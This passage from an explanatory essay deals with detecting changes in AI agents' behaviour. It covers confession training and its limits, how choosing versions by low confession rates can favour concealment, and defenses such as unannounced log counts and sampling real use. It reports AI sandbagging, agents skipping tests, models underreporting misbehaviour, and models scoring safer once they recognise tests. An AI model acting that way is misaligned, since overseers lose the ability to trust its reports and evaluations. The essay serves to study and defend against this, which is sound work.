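In other tests, on kinds of misbehavior that the training hadn't targeted, the trained model was more likely to list its misbehavior as a failure, where the untrained one had often said it was unsure. Results for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) appeared to get worse, but most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence. These tests tempted the model to misbehave but gave it little reason to lie about it afterwards,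 so the gains may come as much from more thorough confessions as from more honest ones.

Barak and colleagues report other limits. A model that failed because it was confused is less likely to confess, because it hasn't detected the failure. A model may also answer honestly about the problems it is asked about but leave out one that nobody thought to ask about. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its reasoning.

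For detecting drift, a confession has an advantage over the self-reports that failed in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, because it covers one finished piece of work that the model can still see, so the model doesn't have to estimate a rate. But an update to the model's weights can change how often it confesses, just as it can change how the model grades itself. If an update doubles how often the bug-fixing agent skips its tests and halves the share of skips it confesses to, the company receives as many confessions as before. It can discover the change only by checking the confessions against the log.

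The separate reward is also easy to undermine. If a company starts choosing between versions of its agent by how little they confess, it will favor versions that misbehave less and versions that admit less, and the company can't tell from the confession rate which kind it has chosen.

### Defenses

The first defense is to keep some measures out of training. This is hard because choosing between versions by their scores also puts pressure on a measure. Suppose a company builds ten versions of its agent, all of which run the tests in 62% of sessions, and measures each one on 500 sessions. The best of the ten will show about 65% by chance alone. If the company picks that version, it should measure it again on new sessions before announcing an improvement. Published measures can also end up in training data. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that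 models that have learned how safety tests are designed may score as safer, even when they never mention being tested.

Unannounced counts are a second defense. Counting actions in ordinary logs requires no test question, so the agent has nothing unusual to recognize. The company can also choose which action to count after the sessions have ended, so that neither the agent nor its developers know the target in advance. The engineers still have to set the counting rule before they look at the results. Customers and outside researchers can't check a secret count, so a company might publish its main counts and keep a few secret.

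The third defense is to sample real use. Companies that monitor their own customers' sessions have the best material. Outsiders have to use public collections, which are unlikely to match any provider's actual traffic, as Li and colleagues warn. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote a transcript affected whether other models thought it was real use. Every judge model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most realistic, mainly because of their style. Replacing the last few replies with new ones from the model under test didn't remove the effect, so they recommend using real conversations with models from the same family.

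Some real users also test the model, for example by trying to get past its safety training, so a sample of real use will contain sessions that look like tests. Privacy is another obstacle, since customers may not want anyone to read their sessions. A count of tool calls has an advantage over a judge here, because it needs only the tool names and a few other fields.

A company that has both test tasks and real sessions can count the same action in each. For the bug-fixing agent, it would compare how often the agent runs the software's tests on the fixed tasks and on similar bugs from customers. A constant gap may only mean that the fixed tasks are easier or that their software is set up differently. A gap that widens after an update is a reason to suspect that the agent has begun to treat test tasks differently from real ones, and the company can investigate this without asking the agent.
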